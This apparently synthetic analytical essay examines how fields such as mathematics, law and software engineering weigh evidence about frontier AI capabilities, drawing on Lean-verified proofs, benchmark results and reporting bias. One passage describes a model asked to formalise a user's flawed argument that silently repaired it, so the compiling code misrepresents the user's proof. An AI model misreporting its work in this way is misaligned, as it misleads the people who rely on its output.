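# How Disciplinary Standards of Evidence Shape Expert Disputes over What Frontier AI Models Can Do

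## What the experts are disagreeing about

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and experts in fields such as mathematics, law, programming, linguistics and cognitive science disagree about what these systems can do. A mathematician who sees a model prove a theorem may conclude that it reasons, while a lawyer who finds a made-up case in a brief drafted by the same model may conclude that it doesn't. Experts disagree partly about plain facts about the models and partly about the standard of evidence, meaning what a field requires before it accepts a claim as shown. People who hold different standards can reach different conclusions from the same output without either of them making a mistake.

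Experts can mean different things when they ask whether a model "can reason", and a model can pass any one of their tests while failing the others. A mathematician might ask whether the model has ever found a correct proof that nobody had given it, or how often it finds one. A programmer may care whether the code works every time. A lawyer usually wants to know whether each step of an argument rests on an authority that exists and supports it. A linguist wants to know whether a model that prefers the grammatical sentence is following the rule or just favouring common words. A cognitive scientist may accept that every answer is correct and still ask how the model produced them.

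Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, collected four verdicts that look irreconcilable. Researchers who tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, thought one could reasonably see it as an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's language models understand language as people do. Yann LeCun has declared that current systems are less smart than a house cat, since they plan and reason poorly and do not understand the world. Other critics see little reason to expect intelligence from a model whose skill comes from enormous size and endless training toward benchmarks. On Nguyen's diagnosis the four are judging performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency, and using one word for all of them. That is right as far as it goes. But LeCun's remark about planning is also a claim that an experiment could refute, and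 a better vocabulary would not settle it. (Nguyen accepts this: clear concepts make disagreements more precise, and do not end them.)

### Tao's template

The mathematician Terence Tao breaks the question down more practically. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an August essay that grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he wrote the claim of AI capability as a template: before long, some AI tools, at some expense and under some degree of human supervision, will manage some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, with some success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality.

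Each "some" is a blank that can be filled in modestly or strongly. Tao argues that mathematicians could carry on much as before if even the modest versions turned out false, but that the profession will find it very hard to keep its present culture if the strongest are true. Many distinct claims lie in between, so two people who argue about "AI capability" without filling in the blanks may be arguing about different claims.

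Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September and October 2026, fill the blanks differently. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gathers research-level problems from people who have solved them but have not published the solutions. In its October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems with no human input, at a total cost of $36 (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls models many times and checks their work), solved nine for $1,888. It uses GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Each system had 24 hours, and thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised solutions.

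*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested the same model on a different task. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős from a list of 652, based on their interest and difficulty. All 68 were still open in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's rules allow one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AIs solved none.

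One expert therefore says that GPT-6 Astra can do research mathematics, a colleague says that it nearly always fails at it, and both have data to support their claims. The gap between their results is too large to be a fluke of small samples. If the problems are treated as random draws from larger pools, a 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 35% to 93% on First Proof and from below 1% to about 10% on the Erdős set. Money does not explain the gap either, since the Erdős test had the larger budget. The difference lies in the tasks. Every First Proof problem already had a human proof of at most twelve pages, whereas nobody knew whether the Erdős problems had short proofs. The Erdős test also required proofs in Lean, so a sound prose argument, which a First Proof referee could accept, did not count until the system had written it out in code.

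Changing the tool or the supervision also changes the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. By then, the September Erdős scores could not be read as a limit on AI in general, though they still stand for those models, working alone, on that budget. The field matters as well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the matching index for software engineering. A mathematician and a programmer who each asked which model was best would therefore have gotten different answers.

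Quality is the part of a capability claim that people most often forget to specify. First Proof's count of seven leaves out citation and exposition, and its reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A mathematician who requires an acceptable proof to credit its sources would therefore put the score at four or lower. For publication, Tao thinks the human authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on the result, and he considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete even after a computer has verified it.

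One set of results can also yield several headlines. For the previous round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems and reported that at least one of them received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this count combines results from all four systems and is not a 70% score for any one of them. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* presented the best model's six or seven roughly correct answers as a near-failing grade. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) later reported that a newer system, Ansatz, had passed all ten, but an AI verifier had accepted nine of the solutions and the tenth was a partial result. In June, at least two human experts had refereed each solution that passed.

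### Why experts want different evidence

Some of this is carelessness, but careful scientists also differ over what counts as showing that something is true. The classic study of this is *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), in which the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared laboratories in high energy physics and molecular biology. She used the phrase "epistemic culture" for the arrangement of habits, instruments and institutions through which a field comes to know things.

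Particle physicists told Knorr Cetina, in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". Physicists cannot read a particle's mass off a detector the way they read the time off a watch. They spend far more time on designing the detector and learning its faults than on data, and they report a measurement only with long lists of corrections and error terms. They also treat disagreement between theories as a source of error. In early 1991 they had about 45 rival sets of functions describing the density of quarks and gluons inside the proton, and no way to tell which was right. They preferred to run their calculations with all of them and count the spread between the answers as one more uncertainty, whereas sociologists or biologists would have formed camps.

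Molecular biologists worked in nearly the opposite way. When a reaction failed, they usually varied the procedure, tried again, and kept whatever worked, rather than studying the cause. Knorr Cetina insists that this is no less effective and that it suits the material, because if a piece of carrier DNA produces the wrong protein, no calculation can subtract the error afterwards, and somebody has to remake the carrier until it works.

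Both temperaments are easy to recognise among people who test AI. If a model fails a puzzle, one researcher will want to know how much of the failure came from the prompt, the harness or the grader before drawing any conclusion about the model. Another will change the prompt, try again, and count the first success as the finding. This is only an analogy, because Knorr Cetina studied two laboratory sciences long before language models existed, and did not include mathematicians or lawyers in the comparison.

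More recent writers apply the idea to AI directly. Nguyen points out that the field draws on computer science, statistics, engineering, cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy, each with its own aims and standards, so no single standard of rigour can cover it. Nguyen instead divides rigour into conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (systems that perform reliably). Modern deep learning has advanced much further in operational rigour than in the other two, which Nguyen treats as the distinctive path that AI took, with gains and costs. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, also trace differences in method to differences in what disciplines accept as sufficient evidence, but they are more critical. They argue that AI researchers have mistaken one kind of rigour, the correct application of mathematical and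 computational methods, for the whole of it, and that this mistake has contributed to exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence do most of the work in disputes over frontier models.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Field that tends to favour it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verified success (an existence proof) | Can it happen at all? | Mathematics | Taking the best result for the usual one |
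| Success rate | How often, on these tasks? | Software engineering, machine learning | Taking a score on chosen tasks for a score on all tasks |
| Checkable source | Does a real authority support this statement? | Law | Counting the failures that came to light and not the uses |
| Controlled contrast | Does the answer change when only the relevant feature changes? | Linguistics, experimental psychology | Taking trouble with the test's format for a missing ability |
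| Known mechanism | What process produced the answer? | Cognitive science | Taking an unfamiliar process for the absence of the ability |

AI evaluators already use the term "existence proof." Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* applies it to the research results that AI systems had produced on their own by July 2026, then discusses what such results leave open, first noting that mathematical results vary greatly in significance. Success rates need similar care, because the rate of succeeding at least once in k attempts (which programmers write as pass@k) differs from the rate of succeeding in all k (pass^k).

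The disagreement about mechanism differs from the others. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models often produce outputs indistinguishable from human judgments, but that the process behind them is not judgment because the models form no beliefs, do not monitor their own errors and have nothing at stake. No number of correct answers could count against that position. For the same reason, it is little help in predicting which answers the next model will get right.

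### Competence, elicitation, denominators and construct validity

Competence is what a system can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A person who knows how to multiply will still get a product wrong late at night, and nobody concludes that they never learned. A model's errors are harder to interpret. Nguyen mentions systems that solve research-level problems but have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. We cannot tell from the wrong answer alone whether the system slipped or does not fully understand decimals.

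Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, attempts and human help that people use to draw out a model's best performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much it can affect a score on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. It scored 99.9%, for less money, with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. An expert who saw only the standard run would have reported a serious weakness in the model, though the low score was mostly due to the surrounding software discarding that reasoning.

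A denominator is the number of attempts or uses that produced the reported successes or failures. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares that figure with the roughly 4,000 problems the model had faced, which gives 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues still call the result insanely impressive, which is reasonable because these were major open problems. In this case the denominator is at least known. Tao complains that successes are made public while failures are not, and that the number of attempts, the computing power and the human help often go undisclosed. Adamczewski and Bloom use the phrase "a numerator without a denominator" for announcements of this sort.

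A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. One problem in First Proof's second batch closely resembled a problem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in a published paper. Three of the four AI systems solved the new problem by translating the old proof, and several solutions reused Schwartz's terminology and even his labels without citing the paper. The solutions count as successes at research-level mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether they measure an ability to find new ideas or to adapt a proof from the literature. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the systems did best where the literature already contained something similar.

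### Whether discipline explains the disputes

Experts' fields are only loosely tied to the kinds of evidence they want. Some mathematicians want more than existence proofs. Tao is asking for failure counts, Bloom helped build a benchmark with a fixed budget, and the four mathematicians who lead First Proof are running double-blind trials. Experts in the same field can also reach very different verdicts. Hinton and LeCun, whose verdicts are the furthest apart in Nguyen's collection, shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks.

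Other things could produce the same pattern. Lawyers and mathematicians try different tasks, often with different models and very different budgets. Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether a capability claim is true with whether they would like it to be. It is an open question whether an expert's field still predicts their verdict after accounting for the model and task.

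## Machine-checked proofs and counts of solved problems

A single complete proof can settle a mathematical question because the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on how often anyone manages to prove it. Doctors testing a drug want to see hundreds of patients because any one who recovers might have recovered anyway. It doesn't matter how many drafts of a proof failed first, or whether a professor or a language model wrote it. As Tao puts it, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

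A proof shows much less about the model that produced it. It shows that the model could do at least this much with the help it had, but not how often the model would succeed on similar problems or what it would have done alone. Suppose a model gets one attempt at a problem drawn at random from a large pool, and solves it. The 95% lower confidence bound on the model's success rate across the pool is then only 5%, because a model that solves one problem in twenty would have a 5% chance of doing the same. Real announcements are usually even weaker evidence, because people choose the problem and then decide whether to announce the result.

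### Four checks on the Riemann proof

The most striking example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It is the claim that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge also proved the same for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an accompanying paper.

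No referee could read 17 million lines, and referees' usual shortcuts don't work well on AI-written proofs. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe how experienced mathematicians judge a long argument by its "smell" before checking the steps. This works on human authors because people who lack the intuition to find a correct proof usually make surface mistakes too. Models write smoothly whether or not the argument is correct. Klowden and Tao mention AI-generated mathematics that looks flawless but contains the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

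In a formal proof, a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), so the proof does not have to seem plausible to a human reader. Until recently, writing such proofs was too laborious for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days.

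Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog, listing four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, used these questions as a checklist. One day after the release, they declared full confidence in the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

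Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the English one. Lean cannot check this because it has no access to the intended meaning. Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would. An expert would spot this mistake at once, but some statements are far longer. One pending Lean version of the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines to state. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the successful proof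 the best evidence that they are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case by comparison. Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's one-line definition, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted. The definition requires every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, excluding −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s = 1 (where the function blows up).

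The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. For a very large proof, this can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of every check. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library and got the same exported proof file.

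Code can compile and still prove something other than the advertised theorem. An author might call a theorem "the Riemann hypothesis" after changing a definition it depends on, or add the hard part as an assumption. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves, and the two were identical. Sutherland also listed the axioms the proof depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones.

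Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. This had happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid because it used a flaw in Lean's kernel that let through a proof of a contradiction. An unrelated flaw in a week-old version of nanoda kept it from catching the problem.

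Specialists drew different lessons from this. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. Paulson knew of no case in which an outside checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out that the false proof required a different bug in each of two programs. He also reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a security-focused AI to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one the AI found. These results show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses, which Paulson had doubted, although the bugs were found by deliberate search and had not put any false theorem into circulation.

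The outside checkers mattered for the Riemann proof because Sutherland compiled it with Lean 4.33.1. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits had announced a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to and including that one. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the firm used the bug to get a blue tick for a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. A tick from Lean 4.33.1 alone would therefore have been weak evidence. Sutherland ran the exported proof through nanoda, which accepted it in 28 minutes, and through a newer checker, con-leche, which took just over three.

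Con-leche, unusually, comes with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof, so there is some circularity. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, also warns that the compiler underneath con-leche could have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker, con-ron, which relies on a different compiler. The Lean and Mathlib communities are a little more confident than de Moura, writing that the two programs provably cannot accept a false proof. Still, a false Riemann proof would have to exploit a different bug in each of several programs, and I see no realistic way for that to have happened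 by accident.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and Brian Conrad had been reading for months. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Experts could not vouch for Masullo's draft even though they could read it, whereas they had certified Alpöge's proof within a day without being able to read it in any ordinary sense.

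### What the Riemann proof shows about Claude

The four checks establish that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work was Claude's. Torres cites reporting in Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with a batch of OpenAI results from October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge says that the key ideas already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude from there to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then went far beyond him, partly in areas of number theory that he doesn't know well. This supports a strong claim about what Claude and a gifted number theorist can do together. It doesn't show that Claude could have proved the hypothesis alone or with a less able partner, because nobody has reported trying either.

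Anthropic says that Claude worked "largely autonomously" on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude was putting known mathematics into Lean. This is evidence that Claude can work independently for a long time on a problem with a known solution, while the Riemann proof is evidence that it can make discoveries with expert help. Together, they do not show that it can make discoveries without help. People outside mathematics have nonetheless drawn very large conclusions from the Riemann proof, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes some of them.

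An earlier attempt gives some idea of how results depend on the set-up. Anthropic had already asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed. It did find a lesser new result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work. A single attempt under one set-up is weak evidence about what Claude would do under another. A sceptic who had seen only the earlier failure might reasonably have concluded that the hypothesis was beyond Claude's reach, but would have been wrong. For the same reason, the November success doesn't establish a high success rate.

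### What Lean does not certify

When an AI company publishes a written proof along with Lean code, Lean checks only the code, and the written argument may be quite different. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how easily the two can differ when an AI translates between them.

Their simplest example is a school exercise to show that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user argued that the roots are −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative on the given range. The user had swapped the multiplicities. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The claim does follow from the correct factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The user asked GPT-6 Astra to write "this argument" as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the correct multiplicities and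 returned a valid proof.

Most users would welcome the correction, but anyone who inferred from the compiling Lean version that their own proof was right would be mistaken. An AI that aims for code that compiles has good reason to repair a broken argument rather than translate it faithfully. In another example, the written proof and the Lean proof are both sound but different. The user proves that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A by changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model skips the change of basis and uses symmetry directly.

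Bastounis and colleagues then examine a much bigger case, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a long paper with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a function on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and N takes the derivative in one fixed direction. Solving for φ involves dividing each Fourier coefficient of F by a number that can get close to zero, so φ is less smooth than F. The lemma bounds this loss of smoothness. According to the paper, bounding the first m derivatives of φ requires the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires the first m + 5.

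The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. In the paper, the four additional derivatives make the Fourier coefficients shrink like the inverse fourth power of the frequency, and the division removes one power. The remaining three are enough for the sum to converge, since any power above two suffices in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one derivative for the division and then applies a general lemma that uses four more, five in total. This estimate is cruder and gives a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues found the same mismatch in several other places, and in a later estimate on pressure the Lean bound includes a quantity that does not appear in the paper's bound.

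None of this puts the theorem in doubt, and Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. A mathematician who formalises a long argument will often settle for a cruder bound if it is good enough. But because of the mismatch, the Lean code cannot replace refereeing of the paper. Lean has verified only the version with five, so a reader who wants to use the sharper estimate in other work still has to check it.

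Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate faithfully in general. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in a precise sense, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. I would give this result little weight in practice, because it concerns the worst case over all possible texts. People can compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

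Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoids this problem because it came with no written proof that could differ from the code. The problem will return as people write explanations of the proof. Each explanation will need its own check, by readers or by a fresh formalisation, because the November 21 certificate won't cover it.

### Counting the failures

Reporting bias is the distortion that results when people publish their successes but not their failures. If one company solves ten of the 1,000 open problems it tries, and another solves ten of twelve, their announcements of ten verified proofs would look the same, even though the second company's success rate is about 80 times as high. Lean doesn't correct this bias because it only checks the proofs it is given and doesn't show how many attempts failed.

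Mathematicians have always published their proofs without reporting their failed attempts. In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with Patel, Tao guesses that Johannes Kepler had many ideas about the planets that he never published because they didn't fit the data. Journal editors don't want an account of every failed approach, and readers don't need one to know whether a theorem is true. The omission becomes a problem only when people use theorems to judge the ability of whoever or whatever proved them. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how many conjectures it tried and failed to prove, which mathematicians seldom had to ask about a colleague.

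Even the failures that become public are not a fair sample. Anthropic disclosed Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in a post about the new result that came out of it. The company would have had much less reason to write about an attempt that produced nothing.

The First Proof project avoids reporting bias by fixing the list of problems before any system sees it. In the second batch, whose results came out in June, the four AI systems used models that were public by May 28, and experts refereed the answers for exposition as well as correctness, as Tao describes. An answer passed if the referees judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Computing costs ran from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because the list was fixed, the results include the three problems that no system solved as well as the seven that at least one did.

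With a combined count of seven, the best system could have passed anywhere from two to all seven of those problems. If the four systems had succeeded independently, each would have needed only a 26% chance per problem for the group to reach 70%. But the best model came close to the combined count on its own. In the October batch, GPT-6 Astra matched that count alone, at an average cost of $3.60 per problem. The two batches used different problems, so this is not a clean measure of progress.

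OpenAI's release of October 6 is much larger and harder to read. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes a repository of 722 articles, with "OpenAI" as the only author. Quanta counted 377 results, while Leech and colleagues counted 372 open problems. These are counts of different things, so the gap between 722 and 377 does not mean that half of the work failed.

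The known denominator, roughly 4,000 problems, makes the release far more informative than most announcements, but it doesn't show whether the models tried each problem once or fifty times. OpenAI also says that its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, but that average leaves out the time spent on problems they didn't solve. If the models had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would have been about 32 hours per problem solved, and more if they spent longer on the failures.

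Counts of successes should also distinguish papers that come with Lean code from papers whose main theorem Lean has checked. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and a sign error has since forced the retraction of three that did not. Buzzard reports on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or about 13%, the code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard expects the rest of the code to pass his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

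### Whether an unread proof is enough

Many mathematicians accept that the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem but are still dissatisfied. In August, Tao described what they may feel is missing. He starts with the simplest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and keeps finding ways to meet it that nobody would want. People can produce large numbers of wrong solutions, so the solutions need verification. A verified proof may be one that no human understands, so somebody has to explain it clearly. The explanation does little good if no one takes it up, so other mathematicians must digest the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the important results have to enter textbooks, usually in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao ends up with five stages (generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and incorporation into the standard theory) and argues that mathematicians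 had only ever made the first an explicit goal.

For most of history this hardly mattered, because a person who found a proof generally understood it, wrote it up, and taught it to students. AI speeds up the early stages far more than the late ones. Tao warned of "proof indigestion", in which verified proofs pile up faster than anyone can explain them, and of a major theorem whose proof no human understands well enough to explain. Three months later the Riemann proof fitted that description. Torres reports that on the day it was released, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, with the Riemann proof last.

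Progress on the third stage has been quick but partial. Alpöge first explained that he had released only the Lean proof because the written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. A few days later he admitted that this number was a joke, and that he had padded the text because he finds big numbers funny. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still too long for anyone to read.

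The Lean proof itself has shrunk far more. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The shorter version proves the same five theorems, and it passed all six checkers that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran on it. Much of what made the first proof unreadable was evidently padding and detours.

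Rubinstein is also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the guide's 265-page draft of November 22. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates. It proves the estimates, but it reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore follow the overall argument but still has to trust Lean for the hardest part.

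The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue against unread proofs in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They start from the idea that a proof lets you believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because you can, in principle, go through it yourself. Published proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, but they persuade experts because experts who understand an argument can fill the gaps and fix the mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. By that standard, 17 million lines of Lean are not yet a proof in the full sense.

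Friedman, writing on Proofs and Prompts a week before the Riemann announcement, reached a similar position from his own experience. He believes results that Lean has verified and calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He will not say he knows OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself.

One obvious reply, which De Toffoli and Duede partly concede, is that mathematicians already take a great deal on trust, since nobody can check every result they use from outside their own specialty. The Riemann proof may even require less trust in people than an ordinary long paper does. Sutherland's page gives the commands for repeating the fastest check, which takes under four minutes on a large server, so nobody has to take his word for it, though they must trust the software. Trusting software differs from following an argument, but I don't think it makes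 belief in the theorem any less justified. De Toffoli and Duede's case is stronger on insight, which rerunning the check does not provide.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be worth having. It is not sufficient because mathematicians want methods and concepts as well as knowledge of which statements are true. They draw on Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, since people invent most of their tools while struggling to find proofs. Correctness is not necessary because some failed proofs have been enormously fruitful. On this view, generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

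The Riemann proof shows that correctness and understanding can come separately, but it also makes another of Rav's claims hard to maintain. In Weatherall and Wolfson's summary, Rav held that automated provers can't have new ideas at all. Torres notes that number theorists were discussing what the new ideas in the proof might open up on the day it appeared. Unlike an oracle that only answers yes or no, a formal proof contains an argument that people can study, and Sernau and Rubinstein had begun doing so within days.

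In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took up the same theme in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, arguing that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The two sides largely agree on the facts, so the dispute is about values.

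Defenders of formal proof mostly answer that correctness and understanding are separate achievements, and that securing one takes nothing away from the other. Hales puts reliability first, because science and civilisation depend on mathematics being right. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad, whose view Weatherall and Wolfson describe, holds that a correct informal proof is one that people could formalise with enough work. He adds that what makes a proof illuminating also helps readers judge whether it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities kept correctness and understanding separate in practice when they certified the Riemann proof and then said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

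I find this reply convincing about truth. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves cite an earlier paper in which De Toffoli and John Burgess argued that many disputes over formal proof are only about words, and whether Alpöge's code counts as a "proof" looks like one of them. But the distinction matters in practice for judging AI, because explaining a proof is a separate ability, and models can fail at it. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the new idea too quickly. They can also read too smoothly, with no sign of which steps were hard. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers and filling the margins with frustrated notes.

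## Success rates and consistency in software work

Software engineers usually build things that have to work repeatedly, for different customers and without supervision, whereas a mathematician needs a proof to succeed only once. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compare this with aviation, where people trust an aircraft because it flies repeatedly and in all weathers. An engineer who hears that an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) has rebooked a passenger's flight will therefore ask how many times it tried.

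If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chances of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and in all k (pass^k) are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

El Filali and Bedar give the example of a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³, or about 34%.

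The right measure depends mostly on whether anyone can recognise a good attempt before it takes effect. Lean makes pass@k the natural measure for proofs, because it rejects the failures and they cost only computing time. A programmer with good tests can likewise generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, although project maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test. An agent that issues refunds has no such filter, so the company that runs it has to care about every attempt. (An attacker who needs only one break-in cares about pass@k.)

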